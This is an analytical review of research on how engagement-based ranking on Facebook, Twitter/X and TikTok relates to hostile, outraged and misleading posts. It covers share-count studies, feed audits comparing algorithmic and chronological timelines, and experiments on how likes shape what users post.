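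The word counts show whom a post mentions, but not whether it is hostile to them. One of the most shared Facebook posts from liberal outlets, for example, announced that President Trump had been impeached. Rathje and colleagues infer hostility from readers' responses, because each word about the other side was associated with 119 percent more "angry" reactions on Facebook, but readers can also be angry at the news in a neutral post. The period studied also matters, because much of the important news while Trump was in office was about liberals' opponents. Trump's name alone doesn't explain the result, however. When the researchers counted only general labels such as "Democrat" or "right-wing", the estimated increase in shares rose to 91 percent.

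Politicians' tweets from the same years provide a more direct check on tone. One collection contains 260,605 tweets about the parties and their leading figures, posted by 563 US politicians between the 2016 and 2020 elections. Of these, 35 percent praised the author's own party and 29 percent attacked the other one. (Two people judged the tone of a sample, and a machine-learning classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest.) The median attack got 57 likes and 22 retweets, compared with 29 and 9 for the median tweet of praise, and a gap remained after adjusting for followers, topic and time of day. Most engagement with politicians' tweets comes from a small, politically active minority, so these numbers don't measure what a typical user prefers. They still give politicians a reason to attack more often. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply,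 not only what users believe* that ranking also affects posters, who learn from it which posts spread.

On TikTok, the advantage of insulting language looks much smaller. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) used software to rate the speech in 51,680 political videos for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. Toxic videos drew 2.3 percent more likes, comments and shares than similar videos with the same number of views (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 2.8 percent). A typical partisan video in the sample had about 700 such interactions, so the difference is about 16. The advantage was smaller in nonpartisan videos. Toxicity added an estimated 3.5 percent in videos about immigration, but the confidence interval includes zero.

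The TikTok figure is much lower than Rathje and colleagues' partly because it compares videos with equal views, while a share count also depends on how many people saw the post. Partisan videos got about 2.2 times the median views of nonpartisan ones. The TikTok sample was also not random. The study's appendix, *Data collection & feature extraction* (2025), describes a search that began with a keyword and then identified politically active users.

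The engagement advantage of attacks can change after a political crisis. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around two events of July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Trump and President Biden's withdrawal from the election. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive right after each party's leadership came under threat. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* found the same shift in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. Such events could therefore change what a feed shows even if its users have not changed.

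### Moral-emotional language

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, give the best estimate for moral emotion. They pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations in all, and found that each additional moral-emotional word multiplied the expected number of shares by 1.12, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.19. (FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records 1.13 and an interval of 1.06 to 1.20 from the paper's abstract.)

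The original 2017 study, based on tweets about three polarizing issues, estimated that each moral-emotional word multiplied a post's shares by 1.20. Brady and colleagues repeated it in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and got 1.15. The effect held up, but the pooled estimate of 12 percent per word is two fifths smaller than the original 20 percent. The gap widens as posts use more of these words. A post with four would get 107 percent more shares than a post with none under the original estimate, and 57 percent more under the pooled one.

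Critics had questioned how much can be inferred from counting dictionary words in large collections of tweets, since a word list ignores context. Brady and colleagues also used the language model GPT-3.5 to identify moral-emotional content and found the association again, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the word list. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias that the observational studies share, such as one caused by a ranking algorithm that gave emotional posts more reach in all of them.

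*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarizes a common explanation of the effect as motivation, attention and design. People share moral-emotional posts to affirm their group identity, such posts catch the eye, and features such as likes and ranking algorithms amplify both. Only design concerns the platform, and motivation and attention alone could produce a correlation between moral-emotional words and shares.

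### Outrage and unreliable news

Misleading posts may gain engagement through the outrage they provoke. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, using about 1.06 million links on Facebook, 44,529 tweets, and two experiments with 1,475 participants in total. The platform data come from 2017 and from August 2020 to February 2021. In these data, a link counted as misinformation if it led to a website that professional raters considered unreliable, so the measure includes accurate articles on those sites and misses false ones in respected newspapers.

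The researchers measured outrage by counting "angry" reactions on Facebook and using a classifier to detect it in Twitter replies. Links to unreliable sites provoked more outrage than links to reliable ones on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that responses contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high across four datasets. Unreliable sites may have angrier readers, so in one dataset the researchers compared links of both kinds that the same users had posted. The odds were still 1.57 times as high for the unreliable sites.

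Posts that provoked outrage were shared more, whether their source was reliable or not. The estimates for Twitter are very large, with overall ratios between 2.4 and 10 in three datasets, but they may be partly inflated because tweets that more people see collect more replies, and each reply is another chance for someone to express outrage. On Facebook, the association remained after the researchers adjusted for audience size, and it was somewhat stronger for unreliable sources. On Twitter, it was stronger for unreliable sources in two datasets and for reliable ones in the third.

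One of the experiments avoids the problem of reach. In it, 730 Americans said how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Half the headlines were chosen because they provoked outrage. Participants were more willing to share these, by about the same amount for true and false ones, and whether a headline was true made no significant difference. Outrage may therefore help misleading news mainly because unreliable sources provoke more of it, not because people prefer false stories. But the headlines were real, so the outrageous ones may also have differed from the others in topic or importance.

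The evidence that outrage makes people careless about the truth is less clear. In the second experiment, outrage had no significant effect on how well 745 participants told true headlines from false ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. On Facebook, links with more "angry" reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. But McLoughlin and colleagues found similar associations for the other emotional reactions, so the pattern may apply to emotional news in general.

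### The small audience for misleading content

Most people may seldom see misleading posts, even if those posts earn a lot of engagement. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies, mostly from the United States, that measured what people saw or visited. Around the 2016 election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. Untrustworthy sources supplied 6.7 percent of the political links that users saw on Twitter during the campaign. In a study that also counted television, fake news sites made up 0.1 percent of Americans' media consumption.

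Exposure was also concentrated among a few users. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious sites, which means they saw about 400 times as many of these links per person as other users did. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

These figures could be too high or too low. Rating whole websites exaggerates the amount of false content, because much of what an unreliable site publishes is true. It also misses false claims by politicians and mainstream media, which Budak and colleagues consider a major way falsehoods reach large audiences. The Twitter figures are ten years old and may not apply to today's feeds, which contain many posts from strangers. Budak and colleagues also expect exposure to be higher in many countries outside the United States and Western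 Europe, where platforms spend less on moderation and researchers have far less data.

Because exposure is so concentrated, the average effect can be close to zero even if some people change a great deal. Suppose misleading posts increase hostility by 0.5 SD in the 1 percent of users who see most of them and don't affect anyone else. The average effect is then 0.005 SD, and a simple experiment would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the researchers recruited only from the most exposed 1 percent, about 63 people in each group would be enough. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that reducing exposure to misleading information may have small effects because most users do not encounter it.

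A null average effect doesn't rule out harm to a small group, but it isn't evidence of such harm either. According to Budak and colleagues, the heaviest consumers of false and extremist content often already held extreme views and sought it out. Further exposure might not change their beliefs much, though it could still affect what they do. Budak and colleagues recommend that platforms and researchers measure exposure in this group instead of relying on averages.

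The argument about rarity applies much less to hostility. Prominent politicians and large news outlets often attack the other side, as the 29 percent of politicians' tweets about the parties illustrates. Someone who never sees a link to an unreliable website can still see insults every day. An experiment with ordinary users is therefore more likely to find effects from hostile posts than from misinformation.

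### Appeal, reach and choice of accounts

A post's share count is the number of people who see it multiplied by the fraction who share it. Suppose a calm post reaches 10,000 people and gets 100 shares, while an attack from a similar account gets 167. The attack may also have reached 10,000 people, of whom 1.67 percent shared it, or the algorithm may have shown it to 16,700 people, who shared it at the same 1 percent rate as the calm post. Either would produce 167 shares. Rathje and colleagues and McLoughlin and colleagues both acknowledge that they could not determine how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

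Users' own choice of which accounts to follow is another possible cause. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) studied a random sample of 1.5 million Twitter users over four years and found that users preferred politicians, pundits and news organizations on their own side. An account that attacks the other party every day is likely to attract followers who enjoy attacks and share them. Adjusting for the number of followers doesn't correct for this, because two accounts with 100,000 followers each can have very different audiences. The same problem affects studies of users. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people more exposed to politicians' false statements used more toxic and outraged language. The exposure may have made them angrier, or they may have followed those politicians because they were already angry.

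Comparing posts by the same account roughly controls for who follows the account, but not for how the algorithm ranks each post. The algorithm can show one post to most of the followers and another to few of them, and it can recommend only one of the posts to people who don't follow the account.

Biswas and colleagues adjusted for views, which removes differences in reach but not in who the viewers are. If TikTok's algorithm shows insulting videos mainly to people who tend to comment on them, those videos will have a high rate of interactions per view, even if most other users would have swiped past. The adjustment can also hide part of the effect. If the algorithm gave toxic videos more views because it predicted that people would respond to them, the 2.3 percent figure excludes the interactions from those extra views.

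William Brady, who co-wrote the outrage study, says in a Northwestern article (2024) that both algorithms and human psychology are to blame for the prominence of toxic content. That is plausible, but share counts are less useful than an audit for measuring how much each contributes.

Some evidence comes closer to isolating how people respond. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement, but describe the results of experiments on simulated platforms as inconclusive. Rathje and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report on an internal Facebook test, in which posts that users had rated "bad for the world" got more engagement. When Facebook tried ranking these posts lower, engagement fell, and the company did not adopt the change. This suggests that other posts did not fully make up for the lost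 engagement, at least during the test.

If hostile posts got more shares only because more people saw them, ranking by total popularity would still place them higher, but a ranker like X's, which predicts each viewer's response, would not.

### Shares, replies and watch time

Many studies use shares as their main measure, but a post that gets many shares may not get many replies or hold people's attention for long. In the Facebook data of Rathje and colleagues, words about the other side strongly predicted comments, shares, and "angry" and "haha" reactions, but not "love" reactions. Words about the author's own side were associated with 57 percent more "love" reactions and no significant change in "angry" reactions or shares. A ranker that gave most weight to "love" reactions would therefore favor praise over attacks. Facebook once announced that it would give more weight to reactions and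 comments in order to bring people closer together. Rathje and colleagues point out that this change may have helped posts about the other side, which drew especially many of both.

On TikTok, which party's videos did better depended on the measure. The median Republican-leaning video had slightly more views than the median Democratic-leaning one (4,428 vs. 4,359), but fewer likes, comments and shares (664 vs. 739).

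Such differences arise because each action has its own purpose and audience. People usually share a post for others to see, so they consider how it will make them look. A reply is an easy way to object. Viewing is mostly private and can reflect simple curiosity. Budak and colleagues describe a study of Facebook in which fake news websites received 7.0 percent of the clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data. Using only the widely shared links would therefore have overstated fake news websites' share of clicks almost threefold.

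A ten-second clip insulting the other party might get the most replies, a tribute to the user's own candidate the most likes, and a half-hour interview about taxes the most viewing time. Any of the three could rank first, depending on how the algorithm weights replies, likes and viewing time. X weights replies heavily, which would help the clip. Even a share can be ambiguous. McLoughlin and colleagues warn that an algorithm may promote a misleading article because people shared it to condemn it.

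None of the studies of hostility, moral emotion or outrage described here measured watch time. Biswas and colleagues counted views, but view counts don't show how long people watched. The evidence that hostile posts earn more engagement is therefore weakest for watch time, which video feeds reportedly rely on and X is working to predict better.

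## Audits of what ranking algorithms select

An audit compares the posts the algorithm chose for a user with those the same user would have seen at the same moment under a simpler rule. This comparison can isolate the algorithm's effect on which posts the user sees, which share counts cannot do.

### Comparing two feeds for one user

Suppose 40 percent of the posts in a woman's algorithmic feed are angry, compared with 30 percent in her chronological feed. The accounts she follows, her temperament and the day's news are the same for both feeds, so the extra 10 percentage points come from the algorithm.

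The algorithm still has some influence on her chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so past recommendations affect whom they follow now. If the algorithm introduced her to some of the angry accounts she follows, their posts count in the baseline, and the audit understates the algorithm's effect.

Other baselines are possible. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) starts from everything that the accounts a participant follows have published. For any group of those accounts, such as politicians, the measure is:

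amplification = (posts shown ÷ (posts published × f) − 1) × 100%

Here f is the fraction of all posts from followed accounts that reached the participant's screen. If these accounts published 1,000 posts and 100 reached the screen, f is 10 percent. If politicians wrote 50 of the 1,000, a proportional share would be 5 posts on the screen. If 8 appeared instead, their amplification is 60 percent. Milli and colleagues report that this audit also found that Twitter's algorithm selected more emotional posts than chronological order would have.

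### Twitter's holdout group

Bouchaud and colleagues adapted their formula from *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), by Huszár and colleagues, who mostly worked at Twitter. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users on the chronological feed. This holdout group contained nearly 2 million accounts that were active every day.

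Huszár and colleagues compared the shares of Twitter users with algorithmic and chronological feeds who saw tweets by elected politicians in seven countries during 2020. They measured amplification as the percentage by which the share was larger among users of the algorithmic feed, so 100 percent meant that it was twice as large. In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it amplified tweets by Conservatives by 167 percent and tweets by Liberals by 43 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the algorithm favored far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones.

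Twitter assigned users to the holdout at random, so the differences in reach are causal. But the study classified tweets by party, not tone, so it provides no evidence on anger or hostility. By 2020 the two groups had used different feeds for about four years, but the published study includes no data on what either group felt or believed.

### Ten tweets from each feed

Researchers outside the company have to collect both feeds from volunteers. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order. They could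 take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings toward the other side | −0.17 SD |
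| Reader's feelings toward their own side | +0.08 SD |

In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues reported that 62 percent of political tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. For out-group animosity, the figures were 46 and 38 percent.

The effects in SD units look larger partly because the researchers averaged each participant's answers over about ten tweets and used the standard deviation of those averages as the unit, which is smaller than the standard deviation of single answers. They also scored nonpolitical tweets as zero for animosity, partisanship and feelings toward each side, so an algorithm that showed more politics would raise the animosity score even if its political tweets were no more hostile than the others. The percentages cover only political tweets, so showing more politics can't be the whole explanation.

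The result for feelings toward the other side comes closest to measuring an effect on the reader, but the measure is narrow. After each political tweet, participants said whether it made them feel worse, better or the same as before about people on the left and on the right. These reactions may soon fade, and the direct question may have prompted some people to report a change they would not otherwise have noticed.

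Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the algorithmic feed to be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their algorithms for whether users return. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey. The main results on the tweets' content held up when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets instead of the readers. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, but the effect on feelings toward the other side was significant for left- and right-leaning participants separately.

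### What users say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. An engagement-trained feed relies mainly on revealed preferences. To compare the two, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet they read, whether they wanted to be shown more like it. Overall, participants rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the political tweets it selected lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's randomized tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so its users were apparently spending more time with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

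It is unclear whether a platform should follow what people do or what they say they want. People may reply on impulse to posts they would avoid on reflection, or they may tell researchers they want calm, serious news because it sounds respectable. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that supports giving weight to stated preferences. Participants were more likely to click on recommendations based on what they actually wanted than on those based on what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed them more. But after receiving recommendations based on their actual preferences, they felt less well off and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

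Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each participant, they scored about twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than the engagement-based one, and made readers happier.

Participants mostly voted out tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement-based one in how it made readers feel about either side. Giving people what they ask for may therefore do little to reduce hostility toward political opponents.

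When several tweets had the same score, choosing those without out-group animosity instead of choosing at random greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions of the ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by engagement. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that its users would welcome.

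Platforms already use some stated preferences, such as survey answers and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve retention. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so they are harder to predict.

### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with people's broader values rather than their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and collected their For You feeds and their feeds of followed accounts. The participants also answered a survey about 19 basic values, including tradition, security, caring and concern for all people. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more or less likely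 to appear in the For You feed.

The comparison covers only posts from accounts the user follows. The algorithm promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition the most, and it demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for all people.

The researchers measured alignment as the rank correlation between the values a person held and the values the algorithm promoted. A correlation of 1 means the two lists have the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, at 0.302, with no difference between the parties. For the algorithm's selection among those posts, the correlation was −0.150. The table gives this result by party, along with the values expressed in posts that participants liked, reposted or replied to in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds.

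| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the algorithm promotes, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What the user likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What the user reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What the user replies to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The mismatch is weak but consistent for Democrats, while for Republicans it is close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study. The researchers appear to have compared everyone's values with one set of estimates for the whole sample. If so, the partisan gap could arise because X promotes tradition and security to everyone, which suits Republicans better, rather than because it treats Democrats differently.

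Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but some replies are confrontations, and X gives predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes. Democrats who argue with conservative posts would then be shown more such posts. However, the study recorded only about 65 replies, or 6.8 percent of the 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, so people replied to a mixture of posts that matched their values and posts that did not. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the explanation causally.

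Some accounts of the study go further than its data. Stanford's article says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but users were less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies. 404 Media's headline, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, calls the mismatched posts ragebait. The researchers rated posts for values, not for anger, so a calm post praising tradition would count as mismatched for a user who cares little about tradition.

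X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and Engadget reported in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the company had not formally responded. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post on 18 August 2026, confirming that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. He said X had fixed this a month earlier by giving the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The post included no definition of ragebait and no data for the reduction.

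The change could help because it raises friends' posts above strangers' arguments. In Mick's reading of the December code, a reply between two people who follow each other is worth 20 points, compared with 5 for other replies in August. If the holiday photo in the example of X's formula had come from a friend like this, it would have scored 0.258 instead of 0.108 and ranked above the stranger's mocking post, which scored 0.182. But a friend who posts political insults would get the same boost. Twenty points is only four times the August figure, so X may have reduced the boost since Bier described it, or Bier may have meant a different calculation.

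### TikTok feeds without a real user

Researchers cannot easily use a feed of followed accounts as the baseline on TikTok, because almost everything in the main feed is recommended. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets, which are accounts controlled by researchers with no real user behind them. Some accounts started by viewing Democratic videos and others by viewing Republican ones, and the researchers recorded what TikTok recommended next. They ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. According to the preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the accounts were in Texas, New York and Georgia.

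PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds* reports that accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the difference was concentrated in anti-Democratic videos. PsyPost also reports that, in the preprint's data, a video attacking a party was 1.78 times as likely as one promoting a party to reach an account trained on the opposite side. The researchers found that the videos' popularity and engagement did not explain the partisan gap.

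Sock puppets let researchers control behavior in a way they can't with volunteers. If two accounts behave alike except for the party whose videos they watch, a difference between their feeds can't come from one user being more irritable than the other. But nobody knows how closely the feeds resemble those of real people, who pause, skip, search and lose interest. The main comparison, between Democratic and Republican accounts, shows that TikTok's recommendations were lopsided, but not that TikTok showed either group more hostility than a feed without engagement-based ranking would have.

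Feeds ranked by engagement do not all lean right. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, the For You feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted news outlets, according to Nature Asia's summary. But *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites a 2023 audit of YouTube by the same researchers that found a lean to the left.

### Agreement and anger

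As in the models, a feedback loop could be driven by agreement, as when a user likes posts from their own side, or by anger, as when a user argues with opponents. Either loop could fill a feed with hostility, because posts from the user's own side often attack the other side. Auditors therefore can't tell which loop is operating from the share of hostile posts alone.

In Milli and colleagues' data, the reader's own side produced 48 percent of the political tweets in the chronological feed and 50 percent in the algorithmic feed. The other side's share was 11 percent in the chronological feed and 16 percent in the algorithmic feed. The larger increase for the other side fits an anger loop better than an agreement loop, and it contradicts the idea that Twitter's algorithm enclosed people in a bubble of like-minded posts.

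Algorithmic feeds might also show more posts from the other side simply because they include strangers. People mostly follow accounts on their own side, and a chronological feed shows only the accounts they follow, so an algorithm that added strangers' posts at random would also raise the other side's share. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at followed accounts. They still found a mismatch, but it was between values rather than parties.

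Their data on likes and replies suggest that both loops could run at once, driven by different actions. Each loop's contribution would depend on how much weight the algorithm gives those actions. Epstein and colleagues cite the 2023 code, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that ratio, if 6.8 of every 100 responses from a user were replies and the rest were likes, replies would supply 66 percent of the total score. At the ratio of 10 in X's August 2026 code, they would supply 42 percent. Rare replies can therefore matter about as much as all the likes together, although only some replies are angry.

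A partisan gap could also arise even if users are not angry. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A system that learned from everyone's behavior might promote such posts to Democrats who had never argued with anyone. The TikTok accounts also received attacks from the opposite side, although they had no human user who could take offense.

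The right remedy depends on which loop is stronger. Giving replies less weight would weaken an anger loop, but it would also make likes and reposts count for more, and these favor posts the user agrees with. Ranking by values has a similar effect. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets X users set how much weight their feed gives to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a danger of this approach.

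### One snapshot and many possible histories

Milli and colleagues found a gap of 8 percentage points in hostile political tweets, but a single audit can't show whether the gap had existed since each user's first week on Twitter or had built up over years as the system learned.

Repeating the audit would help, but the gap between the feeds could still be misleading. The table starts with the audit's figures for out-group animosity and adds three invented outcomes for a year later.

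| Share of political posts with out-group animosity | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 38% | 46% | 8 points |
| A year later, if the system learns to select more hostility | 38% | 54% | 16 points |
| A year later, if everyone posts more hostility | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| A year later, if users follow hostile accounts that the algorithm recommended | 46% | 50% | 4 points |

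In the last row, both feeds have become more hostile, and the algorithm's recommendations caused the change in the baseline. Because the gap between the feeds has halved, a reader of the audit might wrongly conclude that the problem was getting better. To distinguish this case from a real improvement, a researcher would need to track whom people follow, what those accounts post and how the platform changes its formula.

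Milli and colleagues' data contain a very short series of this kind, since 169 participants completed all four rounds, but the rounds took place within 17 days and the main analysis averages them. Epstein and colleagues describe a "flywheel" in which replies bring more mismatched posts, which bring more replies. After collecting people's feeds, they recorded what those people did for a day. The paper does not compare those feeds with later ones, so it is unknown whether the replies changed what X showed next.

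## How engagement changes what people post

Ranking can change which posts people write. Auditors don't measure this effect because they take the available posts as given and record which ones the algorithm picks. Suppose a city councillor gets 12 likes for a careful explanation of the budget and 300 for an insult about the other party. The councillor may write more insults, and colleagues who notice the numbers may copy them. A resident who follows these politicians will then see more insults even in a chronological feed.

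Ranking also creates a second feedback loop, separate from the one between a reader and the reader's user model. Clementson describes ranking as a selection environment, because what posters learn from it gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. On this view, a ranked feed could do serious damage even if experiments find little short-term persuasion, because both groups in an experiment read from the same altered supply.

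Clementson's article is a commentary, so the evidence has to come from other sources. There is fairly good evidence that people adjust their posts to the response they get, but it is much less clear how much of that response is due to ranking.

### Outrage and the previous day's likes

Engineers train recommenders using the theory of reinforcement learning, which also describes how people and animals learn. They repeat actions that bring rewards, especially rewards larger than they expected. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn to express outrage in this way from likes and shares.

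The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about the 2018 confirmation hearings of the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A classifier labeled each tweet as outraged or not. A tweet counted as outraged if it expressed feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt about a perceived moral violation, and also blamed someone or called for punishment. The classifier was correct about 75 percent of the time.

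When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The estimate adjusts for the user's number of followers, how much they tweeted, how much outrage they expressed in the past week, and the feedback on their other tweets.

That is a small effect. If every further doubling added 3 percent, even a tweet with 100 times the usual feedback would predict only about 22 percent more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network. But outrage would not grow by 3 percent every day, because a user whose likes double once and stay at the new level has had only one doubling. The effect was also weaker among users with a longer history on Twitter. The theory predicts this if most people learn early what their audience rewards. A study of experienced users could therefore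 miss larger changes from their first months.

Users in both groups expressed more outrage after larger positive surprises in feedback. If a user's outraged tweets got an average of 5 likes and shares over a week and then 8 in one day, the surprise is +3. The results for disappointing feedback were inconsistent. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more than their absence because platforms display likes so prominently.

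These data can't establish that the likes caused the outrage. An argument that runs for two days could bring a user many likes on the first day and provoke more angry tweets on the second. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for events that affected everyone on a given day, but that adjustment doesn't account for a quarrel involving only a few people.

Users also seemed to learn from what people in their networks posted. Those in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than users with equally extreme views in milder networks, and likes had less effect on them. They may have been copying what they took to be normal, but they may also have joined those networks because they were already outraged.

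### Likes and norms in a simulated feed

To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. For some, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Participants then chose 30 times between sharing an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and after each choice they saw how many likes the tweet received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both networks. In the second, the kind of tweet that was more common in the network earned more likes.

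| Tweets seen at the start | Tweets that earned more likes | First choice | Change in the odds of choosing the rewarded kind, per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outraged (first experiment) | Outraged | Outraged, by 4.9 to 1 | +4% |
| All neutral (first experiment) | Outraged | Neutral, by 1.7 to 1 | +10% |
| Mostly outraged (second experiment) | Outraged | Outraged, by 5.4 to 1 | +3% |
| All neutral (second experiment) | Neutral | Neutral, by 1.5 to 1 | +6% |

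Seeing 12 tweets changed what people chose first, and the likes then changed their choices further. In the second row, participants initially preferred neutral tweets, but at a rate of 10 percent per trial, outrage would become the more popular choice after about six trials. The last row is encouraging for platform designers because participants also learned to share neutral tweets when those earned more likes.

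The participants had an unusual reason to care about likes, though, since their total could earn them a cash bonus. The researchers had also told them to work out what the network preferred. The experiments therefore show that people can quickly learn what an audience rewards, but they are weaker evidence that people would change their posts for likes alone. Participants also chose between ready-made tweets on liberal positions, which is easier than writing an outraged post under their own names.

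None of this work varied the ranking algorithm. Brady and colleagues reason that an algorithm can encourage outrage by bringing it more likes. That is very plausible, but their data, like share counts, don't show how much of the response was due to ranking. They also measured what people expressed rather than what they felt. Someone may learn to sound furious without becoming angrier, so a rise in outraged posts doesn't by itself prove user drift in emotion.

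### Overestimates of other people's outrage

Readers may assume that people who sound furious are furious. Brady, Luo and colleagues (*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, 2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they were around the time they posted, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the messages. The observers rated the users as more outraged than the users had rated themselves. Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more.

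In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage. They also came to believe that hostile communication was more normal and that the groups were more extreme and disliked each other more. A feed could therefore make people believe that their opponents hate them without changing how the groups actually feel about each other.

Together with the experiments on norms, this suggests how outrage could escalate. If people copy what seems normal and overestimate how outraged others are, each person may write a slightly angrier post than the previous person intended. Brady, Luo and colleagues tested only the misperception, not the whole cycle. People would also misread single messages in a chronological feed, but ranking could add to the problem by filling the feed with the angriest messages, which readers then use to judge everyone else.

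### Facebook's change of 2018

The best-known claim that a ranking change altered what people post concerns Facebook. In December 2017, after engagement declined, the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", which it launched early the next year. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the metric gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the poster and the commenter. Bernoff, in *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, adds that comments, shares and reactions other than likes counted for more than likes.

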